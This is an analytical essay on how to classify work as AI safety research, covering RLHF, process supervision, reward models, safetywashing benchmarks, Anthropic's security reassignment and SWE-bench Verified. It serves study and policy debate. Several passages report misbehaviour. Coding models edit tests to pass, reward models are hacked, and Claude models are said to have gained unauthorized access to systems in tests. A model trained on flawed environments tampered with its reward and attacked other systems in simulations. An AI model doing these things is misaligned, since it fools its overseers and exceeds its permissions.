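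Most of the dispute was about how much RLHF had sped up AI progress. Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped it up by a few tenths of a percent from 2017 to 2020, and had perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. He thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially. A critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and the critic estimated that it had led to around $10 billion of extra investment in AI.

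Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a 175-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate the contractors. So RLHF did improve the model, but imitation alone had already improved a good deal on plain GPT-3. ChatGPT also had a stronger underlying model than the original GPT-3, and anyone could use it for free in a chat window, so the critic was wrong to attribute nearly all the difference to RLHF.

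However, an average preference rate may miss what matters most to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot. The company can tolerate slightly dull answers more easily than an occasional threat to a customer. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which behaved erratically in public in early 2023. Outsiders guessed that it had been trained without RLHF. If so, the next-best method had produced something the critic considered commercially unviable. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF didn't. Sydney is weak evidence either way, but the critic seems right to distinguish average from worst-case behavior.

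The two sides ended up closer than they had sounded. The critic assumed total AI investment of $200–500 billion for the year, which made the $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano estimated that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and the critic estimated eight to sixteen. Both estimates were guesses about the effect of the whole product, not just RLHF.

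Other critics make nearly the opposite complaint, that any company selling a chatbot would have paid for this training because customers and regulators would have demanded it. Christiano agrees that someone would have developed RLHF eventually. But the more certain that was, the less the early research can have accelerated anything, and the weaker the case for its additionality. It is hard to argue both that safety researchers caused the boom and that companies would have done the same work without them. More plausibly, the researchers brought the method forward somewhat and are responsible for both the benefits and the harms of having it early.

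The research also had a less direct downside. Dario Amodei, another author of the 2017 paper, told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that his group wanted a language model strong enough to discuss human values with people. According to Hao, he and other safety researchers at OpenAI then trained progressively larger models. Christiano thinks the argument that safety researchers did harm is stronger for their part in training language models than for RLHF. A company that classified compute by motive could have counted some of those training runs as safety work, because researchers needed a capable model before they could align one.

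### Process supervision and the negative alignment tax

Outcome supervision trains a reward model only on whether the final answer was right, while process supervision trains it on a label for every step. The two methods can rate the same solution differently, because a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared process and outcome reward models on MATH, a set of difficult competition-style problems. They hired people to label about 800,000 steps from 75,000 model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 as reward models. The process reward model scores a solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step is correct, so a solution with ten steps at 98% each scores about 82%.

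To test each reward model, the researchers had it score up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, all written by a separate model, and checked the final answer of the solution it scored highest. The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, and did better than the outcome reward model however many solutions it could choose from. On more than 200 questions from recent science and math exams, it picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model.

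The two large reward models were trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions. The large process reward model supplied the labels because human labels would have cost too much. Process supervision again performed better. An earlier comparison on grade-school math had found process and outcome supervision about equally accurate, which Lightman and colleagues attributed to the smaller amount of supervision in that study.

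An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by using a safer method. OpenAI considered process supervision safer than outcome supervision because it rewards a model for reasoning that people have approved, whereas outcome supervision may reward bad reasoning that reaches a correct answer. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported that process supervision also performed better, and so had a negative alignment tax, at least in math. OpenAI hoped this would lead more developers to adopt the method.

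That argument is sensible, but the experiments didn't test it. Lightman and colleagues never trained the solution-writing model against the reward model, so they couldn't see whether process supervision made its reasoning more honest. The LessWrong post *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reproduces part of OpenAI's announcement. One commenter there pointed out that the results concern capabilities and relate to safety only by analogy. Another, who had read only the excerpt, wondered how much "alignment washing" was going on and what unaligned reasoning about a math problem would look like.

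"Negative alignment tax" and "capabilities externality" both describe safety work that also improves capabilities, but the first term presents this as good news. That is fair if the concern is whether developers will use the safer method. But it also means that a company has a commercial reason to do the work without a safety-share pledge. Leike and Sutskever, who co-wrote the paper, announced OpenAI's 20% promise five weeks later. They could have counted more work of this kind toward the promise, as preparation for supervising systems whose answers nobody can check.

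### What happened to it in reasoning models

If process supervision had become the usual way to train reasoning models, the negative tax would have had the effect OpenAI hoped for. In one of the best-documented cases, the Chinese company DeepSeek didn't use it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the simple rules used to reward R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. A program checked whether the final answer was correct or the code passed its tests, and whether the reasoning was between the required markers. The model's accuracy on a 2024 math competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek used no neural reward model for reasoning, whether for outcomes or for steps, because it had found that such models were vulnerable to reward hacking in large training runs and took substantial resources to retrain.

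DeepSeek had tried process reward models early in the project. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how the project developed, DeepSeek dropped them because its researchers found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They also thought that using a model to reward steps would inevitably lead to reward hacking.

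This counts against process supervision as a training method at that scale, but it doesn't contradict the MATH result. A reward model that picks the best of many finished solutions is under less optimization pressure than one that another model is trained against for thousands of steps. DeepSeek also used problems whose answers a program could check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says process reward models weren't needed because the answers were checkable, and warns that outcome rewards alone may not be enough for subjective tasks such as creative writing. Safety researchers worry most about tasks where nobody can check the outcome, and R1's success with rule-based rewards is little evidence about those.

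Researchers continue to work on process rewards. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) note that most reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning still relies on outcome rewards, which give no credit for the correct steps in a solution that later fails. They use process supervision to locate the error, though they acknowledge that process reward models' scores are often noisy. They present the method as a way to improve reasoning, and their abstract opens with capabilities, not alignment.

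The labels have changed too. Human labeling is slow and expensive, so, as *MM-PRM* (2025) explains, many developers now estimate whether a step is good by having a model finish the solution many times from that point. If 12 of 16 attempts reach the right answer, the step gets a high mark. This removes the need for human labelers, but it also removes much of the alignment argument for process supervision, which OpenAI had recommended because it rewards reasoning that humans endorse. A step labeled this way has only been shown to lead to correct answers, so the labels again depend on outcomes, which process supervision was supposed to avoid.

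### What reward models are for now

DeepSeek still used reward models for R1, the finished product, on requests where no program could check the answer. It trained one for helpfulness, on 66,000 pairs of answers, and another for safety, on 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe. An earlier DeepSeek model supplied the preferences in the helpfulness data, so the helpfulness reward model learned mainly from another AI system's judgments. It scored only the final summary that the user would read, while the safety model also scored the reasoning.

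Each general request in DeepSeek's training belonged to either the helpfulness data or the safety data, so a company that trains this way could divide some of its reward modeling into helpfulness and safety work without much philosophical argument. But even the safety work is partly a product requirement, since few businesses want to offer customers a chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

Reward hacking remained a problem even in this limited role. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. Research into why this happens has a strong claim to be safety research, since one of alignment researchers' main worries is a system that learns to satisfy its grader without doing what the grader intended.

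But not all work on reward hacking has an equally strong claim to count toward a safety share. Some hacks make the product visibly worse, as when a coding model edits the tests so that its broken program passes. Customers complain, so the company has a strong commercial reason to fix the problem. Other hacks produce answers that raters and customers like, such as a confident explanation whose mistake they can't spot. Fixing those might even lower a model's ratings. A company has much less commercial reason to study these hacks, so research on them has the stronger claim.

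Christiano similarly asks for an argument that work on RLHF addresses an important failure, rather than assuming that any improvement to RLHF is alignment research. His examples of such work include getting correct answers where human overseers can't easily judge the results, and finding cases where a model seems to have information that its answers leave out. He also wants researchers to reproduce dangerous behavior in controlled experiments, such as a model that turns on its overseers after learning to hack its reward. None of these is standard product training, though success at the first would certainly have commercial value.

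### When a method should stop counting

The simplest rule for a safety-share pledge is to classify work by topic, so that if reward modeling counted once, it always counts. This rewards a company for growing. If the invented lab's next product needs 20 units of reward modeling instead of 8, and the extra 12 are moved from other product training, its reported safety share rises from 14% to 26% without anyone studying a new safety question. The share could be much higher if the lab also counts the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to do math, on the grounds that it descends from RLHF.

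The opposite rule is to stop counting a method once companies routinely use it in products. This penalizes success. Alignment researchers want companies to use their methods, and a team that invented a good one would see its share fall because the company had adopted it. But the company could keep credit for the years when the method was still research. It would only have to move the freed part of its safety share to unsolved problems, which seems reasonable to expect from a promise about research.

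A harder objection concerns safety methods that make a product slightly worse. When training R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language, because the model had been mixing English and Chinese. The reward slightly reduced performance but made the reasoning easier to read. Users may like that enough to justify the reward commercially. If they didn't, a company might keep such a measure only because it counted toward a pledge, and could remove it from training if routine methods no longer counted.

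A better test than routine use alone is additionality, meaning whether the company would still pay for the work if it stopped counting as safety research. By 2022, Ouyang and colleagues had shown that RLHF made models much more useful to customers at under 2% of the original training cost, so from about then OpenAI had good commercial reasons to pay for ordinary RLHF. Those reasons did not guarantee funding for research on how RLHF fails. A safety measure that reduces performance and brings in no customers could keep counting indefinitely, but if it is part of routine training, it belongs on a separate line from research, as safeguard classifiers do.

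The date of the change would still be debatable. OpenAI could have stopped counting RLHF as safety research when some of Christiano's team began applying it in production, when Ouyang and colleagues published their results, or when ChatGPT became popular. Those dates span about two years, and choosing the latest would count much of the work of turning RLHF into a product toward the safety share.

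The invented lab could apply the test to each part of its reward-modeling budget. Suppose five of the eight units train reward models for its next release, two make human labels cheaper to collect, and one goes to finding wrong answers that raters approve of. The lab would pay for the first seven anyway. If it counts only the eighth, its safety share is 7%, half of what it would be if it counted all eight.

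## Reliability work and safety benchmarks that rise with capability

The hypothetical lab could count its five units of reliability work only by widening its category to "safety and reliability". Such work might reduce how often a model invents citations or writes broken programs. As with routine reward modeling, customers would pay for most of it even without the pledge. Reliability is further complicated because a larger model often makes fewer mistakes even when nobody has worked on reducing them.

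### What an extra nine is worth

A model that invents a drug dose or deletes the wrong files can hurt someone, so preventing errors prevents some harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, make a stronger case for reliability, which they measure in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Most systems eventually become reliable enough. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that this never happens when a failure could permanently curtail humanity's potential, because nobody gets a second try. If such catastrophes strike at random at a constant rate, each extra nine makes them ten times rarer, and civilization lasts ten times longer on average.

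That argument is about reliability against catastrophe, but customers mostly buy reliability on everyday tasks, where making fewer errors is also a gain in capability. If an agent must get 100 steps right in a row and errors are independent, it finishes the job 37% of the time at 99% reliability per step and 90% of the time at 99.9%. Removing nine in ten mistakes therefore also lets the agent complete much longer jobs, including a break-in if someone asks for one.

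### The advice to leave capabilities alone

Hendrycks and Mazeika say that greater intelligence has a mixed effect on safety, because a more intelligent model can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage. They therefore want safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, which means making models safer than they would have become by default. Their more cautious advice is to avoid capabilities externalities altogether.

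A more truthful model may be more accurate, better calibrated (its confidence matches how often it is right) or more honest. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty, because the rest of the field already works on accuracy. On that reasoning, teaching a model more facts is capabilities research, while teaching it to admit when it doesn't know could be safety research, although both reduce hallucinations.

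One objection is that researchers need more capable models to study some safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that safety researchers can already work on plenty of neglected problems, and can let others develop new capabilities and use them when they become available. Another objection is that a well-meaning company should race to build powerful AI before its competitors. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any company could predictably keep a large lead, or that racing would reduce risk more than putting the same resources into safety.

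The cautious version of the advice seems too strict as a rule for what counts as safety research. It would exclude methods that make models much safer and slightly more useful, which are the ones companies are most likely to adopt. Improving the balance between safety and capability is a better standard. To test for this, Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure how much a method improves a safety metric and how much it improves a proxy for general capability, such as accuracy on a standard image-recognition test.

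### Where "safetywashing" comes from

In *Safetywashing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Scholl (2022) proposed the term by analogy with greenwashing. Scholl's example of greenwashing was a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron spends little to maintain but a lot to advertise. The AI example was a new company that planned to train models to use every API in the world (the interfaces through which programs operate other software) and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". The term may be older, since one reader remembered people working on AI ethics using it often in 2018.

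Scholl thought that greenwashing often does the environment some good, and that some of the people who do it earnestly care. A company can therefore greenwash without deliberately lying. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *beware safety washing* added that outsiders can look at a company's carbon emissions, but that nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety.

Dan Hendrycks replied to Scholl that he and Mazeika had designed a questionnaire for this problem. Researchers use it to explain how a paper reduces extreme risks and to give evidence that the paper doesn't just advance capabilities. Another reader, who remembered safety forms from psychology courses, expected people to do whatever they wanted and fill in the form just before the deadline. A colleague of Hendrycks answered that a written claim at least gives critics something specific to attack. That is true, but someone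 still has to judge the claim.

### How to measure the overlap

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace such judgments with a measurement. They tested how well a model's general capability predicts its score on a safety benchmark, which is a standard test of a property such as truthfulness. If capability predicts the score well, a company can raise the score just by training a larger model.

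The study covered 26 chat models and 27 base models, which haven't had the later training that turns a model into an assistant. All were open models, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to a Falcon model with 180 billion. Each was scored on 12 tests of general ability, including MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

The results form a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. Ren and colleagues rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of the 12 columns along which the models differ most. A model's capability score is

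score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where each z is the model's rescaled result on one test and each w is that test's weight. Among chat models this one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation across the 12 tests. Mixtral 8x22B scored highest, at 4.85, and the smallest Qwen model lowest, at −7.56. The score also closely follows the computing power used in training, with a correlation of 96.5% among base models.

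Last, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the orders match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Here is a small example with five models:

| Model | Capability rank | Safety rank | Difference, d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
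| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The formula for n models without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. That is a very high correlation, but it is weaker evidence with five models than with 26. Five of the 120 ways to order five models give 0.9 or more, so two unrelated rankings would correlate this strongly about 4% of the time.

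### Which benchmarks rose with capability

Ren and colleagues scored every safety benchmark so that higher means safer. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average among chat models, and the researchers treated anything below 40% as low. These are some of their results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
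| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks to obtain harmful help | −31.4% |
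| MACHIAVELLI, power | Not seeking power in text adventure games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability, though that proportion depends on what counts as high. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, had a correlation of 62.1%. Ren and colleagues call that high, although it is a little below the average correlation between capability tests.

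They argue that intuition is a poor guide to these results. In robustness, for example, someone could defend both ANLI, a set of questions written to fool older language models, and jailbreak tests as measures of how a model copes with an adversary. ANLI scores had an 81.5% correlation with capability, while all three jailbreak tests had negative correlations. Correlations for instruction following also differed by difficulty. The correlation was 57.8% for a test with simple, checkable instructions, but only 16.1% for a test of whether a model keeps to rules while a user tries to talk it out of them.

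The hallucination results matter most for reliability, and they are less clear than the paper's conclusion that hallucinations decrease "across the board" as models improve. On HaluEval, chat models' ability to recognize hallucinations correlated with capability at 89% for dialogue but only 18% for question answering. Recognizing a false answer is also different from not producing one. When chat models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA, truthfulness alone correlated with capability at 32.8%, while a score that also required informativeness correlated at 72.9%. Among chat models, capability therefore correlated more strongly with giving informative, true answers than with avoiding false ones, which a model can also do by declining to answer. Base models showed the opposite pattern, so this may depend on how developers train chat models.

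### Two ways to score calibration

The choice of metric can decide whether a property seems to rise with capability. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, so lower is better. Ren and colleagues found that, across chat models, better Brier scores correlated at 95.5% with accuracy on MMLU. The correlation was 20.1% for root-mean-square calibration error.

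They explain the difference by splitting the Brier score into two parts:

average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

where c is the model's confidence in its answer and p is how often it is right at that confidence. The first part measures miscalibration, and the second shrinks as the model becomes very accurate. Take a weak model that is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% confident. It is perfectly calibrated, but its score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A strong model that is right 95% of the time but says 85% has a score of 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575. The strong model wins easily, although it is the worse calibrated of the two.

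A company could therefore report better "calibration" each time it released a larger model, and the claim could be misleading. But Ren and colleagues also say the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers use it to compare methods on a single model, so it can still be useful in experiments.

### What the correlation can't tell an auditor

A safety-share pledge covers individual projects, but the correlation test compares benchmark scores across many models. If larger models do better on TruthfulQA, that doesn't show how a particular method improved one model's score. The team may have trained the model on more facts, or taught it to recognize popular myths without changing anything else. To find out, someone has to apply the method to a fixed model and measure safety and capability before and after, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended.

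Ren and colleagues reply that such norms have been weak. Early researchers on image corruption used metrics that controlled for capability, but later work drifted away from them. They expect that once a benchmark becomes popular, developers will raise their scores by whatever means is easiest. That is a good reason to design benchmarks on which capability alone can't raise the score, but a weaker reason to drop the controlled comparison from an audit. An auditor can require the comparison before counting the work, a power that benchmark designers don't have over the people who use their benchmarks.

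Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. Ren and colleagues found that scores on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, correlated with capability at 77.7%, and concluded that many oversight methods tend to be repackaged capabilities work. But GPQA's questions are hard so that researchers can test whether people can get reliable answers from a model that knows more than they do. Such an experiment measures how well people do with the model's help, not how well the model does alone. The correlation therefore doesn't show that oversight research is capabilities research, though it does show that a company shouldn't report a higher GPQA score as progress in oversight.

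A reader of adamk, Ren and colleagues' summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), argued that more capable models usually come out later, when developers know more safety techniques, so safety may rise with capability without being caused by it. The reader added that anyone who wanted a low correlation could pick models with extra safety training. adamk, a coauthor, agreed that the correlations don't establish a causal link and depend on the choice of models, and said the paper doesn't claim they will hold for future models. In one case in Ren and colleagues' data, the choice of models changed the correlation's sign. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, which test whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it lacks information, the correlation was 30.8% for base models and −37.3% for chat models.

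adamk treats the correlations as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems larger models won't solve. adamk and colleagues worry that companies may have only a small compute budget for safety once AI systems do much of the research, and don't want them to spend it on goals that amount to making models smarter. This is a strong argument about priorities but a weaker one about what counts as safety research, because a property can matter a great deal even if it improves with scale. A patient who gets a wrong dose from this year's model isn't helped by a more accurate model next year, which may still not be accurate enough.

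Rank correlation also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose the five models in the worked example have safety scores of 50.1, 50.2, 50.4, 50.3 and 50.5. The correlation is 0.9, the same as for scores of 10, 30, 70, 50 and 90. But in the first case, going from the weakest model to the strongest adds less than half a point, so a safety method that adds five points would stand out. Replying to another reader's question, adamk agreed that a benchmark with little spread may be less open to safetywashing even if its correlation is high. He added that the spread can also be small for reasons unrelated to the benchmark's quality.

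Negative correlations with capability need similar care. WMDP lowers a model's score for weapons-related knowledge, so its correlation with capability is about as strong as QuALITY's, but negative. Ren and colleagues can reasonably say that it isn't prone to safetywashing, since training a larger model makes the score worse. This makes WMDP useful for setting incentives, but it doesn't make it a measure of something separate from capability.

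### Later tests of the idea

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study of 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They compared benchmarks with each other instead of with a single capability score. Safety benchmarks that are meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently, so "safer" may mean different things on different tests. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, correlated about as strongly with each other as benchmarks for the same capability did, which gives some support to Ren and colleagues' use of a single score.

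Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ, which is meant to measure bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. This agrees with the earlier study, in which accuracy on BBQ questions that contain the information needed to answer them had a 76.8% correlation with capability. Desai and colleagues say BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report for recent commercial models.

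A benchmark's correlation with capability can also change with the metric and the number of models. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell safe records of an agent's actions from unsafe ones. Across 20 models, MMLU scores had a correlation of 0.71 with average accuracy on the two kinds of record, but only 0.16 with the share of safe records that a model correctly judged safe. Across the first nine models tested, the correlation with that share was 0.85.

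Something similar happened when they compared R-Judge with a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks. With seven models, the two safety rankings seemed to conflict, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of the seven-model sets they drew at random from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A company that could choose its own seven models would have a good chance of finding the correlation it wanted. Ren and colleagues' 26 chat models are a sounder basis, though eight of them are different sizes of the same Qwen model and so aren't really independent.

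A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good either, as Ren and colleagues themselves point out. A program that labels every R-Judge record unsafe is neither capable nor safe, but Wang and colleagues calculated that it would get 0.690 on the benchmark's headline metric, a higher score than five of the 21 models they tested.

### Anthropic's 150 engineers

A staff reassignment at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows how much these definitions can differ in practice. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, describes a company-wide effort to harden its defenses that began in early April. The company temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features.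 Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the move as current and mainly about security. Anthropic says the move came before July, when it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. Unlike the invented lab, Anthropic did move people, but it didn't present this as meeting a promised safety share, and it would be wrong to treat it that way.

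Anthropic didn't say how the engineers divided among the three areas, so assume 50 in each. If only research on preventing serious harm from models counts, almost none of the 150 do, since removing unneeded accounts and retiring old infrastructure is engineering rather than research. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat model theft as a risk in its own right, so a definition based on their paper could include the 50 in security. It would exclude most of the 50 in reliability if the reliability work mainly made the product better at ordinary tasks. The invented lab's "safety and reliability" would include 100. OpenAI said in 2024 that its compute promise covered "safety efforts" across the company, a definition that could include all 150 if protecting customers' data is a safety effort.

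The share also depends on the period measured. If the engineers were away from their usual work for three months, they contributed 37.5 person-years. In a hypothetical company of 3,000 people, a staff count in May would show 5% on this work, but the average over the year would be 1.25%. Counting this work would hardly change a share measured in compute, because closing unneeded accounts takes very little processor time.

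It looks as though Anthropic would have done all of this security work without a pledge. The company says that its Mythos model had become a target for well-resourced attackers, and that its own use of AI agents had outgrown its access controls. Even so, it gave up some product development to do the work, and a report could credit that on a separate line, as with safeguard classifiers.

In the same post, the work that is hardest to classify is Anthropic's repair of its training environments, the tasks and scoring programs it uses for reinforcement learning. In April the company froze changes to them for about a month and flagged over 10% for problems such as broken tasks and rewards a model could get by cheating. To find out what such flaws do, it later trained a model on 80 environments where models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, that model tampered with its own reward and attacked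 other systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

This is good evidence that repairing environments makes models safer. But a company also has commercial reasons to repair them, since unsolvable tasks waste compute and visible reward hacks annoy customers. The results Anthropic summarized cover misbehavior but not how much the repairs improved capability. Anthropic could apply Hendrycks and Mazeika's test by training one model on the original environments and another on the repaired ones, then comparing their cheating and general ability.

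## Agent evaluation: the case of SWE-bench Verified

A training environment and an agent evaluation have the same parts: a task, a computer for the agent to work on, and a program that scores the result. Training uses the score to change the model, while an evaluation reports it to people. Some of them may want to know whether the model has become dangerous, since an AI system that can finish long programming jobs alone might also copy itself to other machines or speed up AI research so much that safety work can't keep up. Others may be choosing between two versions of a coding product. The same test can serve both groups because both want to know how much programming the model can do unsupervised.

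The invented lab described its three units of agent evaluation as a check on dangerous autonomy. OpenAI gave a similar reason in August 2024 for releasing SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies then used to advertise how well their models could code.

### What the test asks

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Each task is based on a real report that has since been resolved. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code. It can't see the tests used to grade its edit. Some of those tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. Others already pass and should still pass afterwards, as a check that the edit hasn't broken something else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

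OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that some tasks were nearly impossible for reasons unrelated to coding skill. In one, a user complained that a function ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required the function to issue a warning with exact wording that the user's report never mentioned.

OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious problem. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject correct answers. In all, OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks and chose 500 of the rest, keeping as many of the longest ones as it could. Even so, the reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take a developer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

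OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original, using the best available scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in repeated steps). Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the improvement didn't come only from an easier mix of tasks.

### The stated safety purpose

OpenAI begins its announcement of SWE-bench Verified with the Preparedness Framework, its procedure for tracking catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI calls the ability to complete software engineering tasks autonomously "a key component of our Medium risk level" for model autonomy. So OpenAI stated the safety purpose at release, rather than adding it later to fill a quota.

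The filtering also served that purpose. Impossible tasks make a model look less capable, and so safer, than it is. This arguably matters more for safety than for sales, because a customer can still compare two models fairly well if the same bad tasks lower both scores, while someone checking whether a model has reached a threshold needs an accurate score.

It is less clear what depended on the threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rates each risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical. A model could reach Medium on autonomy by completing well-specified coding tasks in a simple code repository. To reach High, it had to do open-ended machine-learning work on a production codebase, and that work had to be a significant step toward the model improving itself. OpenAI barred a model from release only if it was still above Medium after safeguards. SWE-bench Verified therefore helped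 measure a level at which OpenAI could still release the model.

This happened in early 2025 with OpenAI's o3-mini. The *o3-mini system card*, the model's safety report, describes it as the first to reach Medium on autonomy, because of its better coding and research engineering. OpenAI released the model with that rating. The rating did have some effect, since OpenAI listed work on how a model might improve itself or copy itself out of the company's control among its preparations for more capable models.

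OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* then made long-range autonomy a research category, meaning an area that might cause severe harm but doesn't yet meet the criteria for formal tracking. The *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the first under the new version, names AI self-improvement as a tracked category and puts both models below High. By April 2025, eight months after the release of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI no longer tracked the risk category it had cited for the test. Coding ability still bears on self-improvement, so the test remained somewhat useful for safety, but less directly.

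### How it became a headline score and why OpenAI dropped it

OpenAI reported SWE-bench Verified scores in safety documents, including the December 2024 system card for o1, which gave 41.3% for o1-preview and 40.9% for o1. But the scores also became standard in announcements of new models across the industry, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score reached 74.9% about a year after GPT-4o's 33.2%, and took another six months to reach 80.9%.

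That slowdown led OpenAI to audit 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Most of the flawed problems had tests that required one way of writing the solution, such as a function name that the description never gave. Others had tests for features that the description didn't mention. OpenAI had picked problems that o3 didn't solve consistently, so the flaw rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. But 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and if all of them were impossible, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, barely above the best reported one.

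GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost unsolvable. One required a parameter that the task description didn't explicitly call for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release history. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months. Memory could therefore explain the whole rise, though it may not.

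OpenAI also had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. This doesn't show that anyone trained on the test deliberately, since the projects are public and many companies train on public code. OpenAI had warned of this in 2024, in the post that released the 500 tasks.

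In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. The two defects it had found push scores in opposite directions. Unfair tests make a model look less capable than it is, while exposure to the benchmark in training makes it look more capable. For a safety threshold, overstating capability is less dangerous than understating it, because it produces a false alarm rather than a missed danger. For a customer, overstating is worse, because she pays for an ability the model may not have. OpenAI's main complaint was that a rising score no longer meant better real-world software development, which is chiefly a problem for people measuring progress.

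### MLE-bench and PaperBench

Two later OpenAI tests came closer to the research ability that the framework associated with High. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) built *MLE-bench* to help understand the risk that automated engineers would accelerate AI research. It uses 75 past contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model. An agent gets 24 hours and one graphics processor (GPU) per contest, and earns a medal if its result would have placed high enough among the human entrants. The best agent, built on o1-preview, won medals in 16.9% of the contests with one attempt at each and 34.1% with eight. GPT-4o's rate ranged from 0.8% to 8.7% depending on the scaffold.

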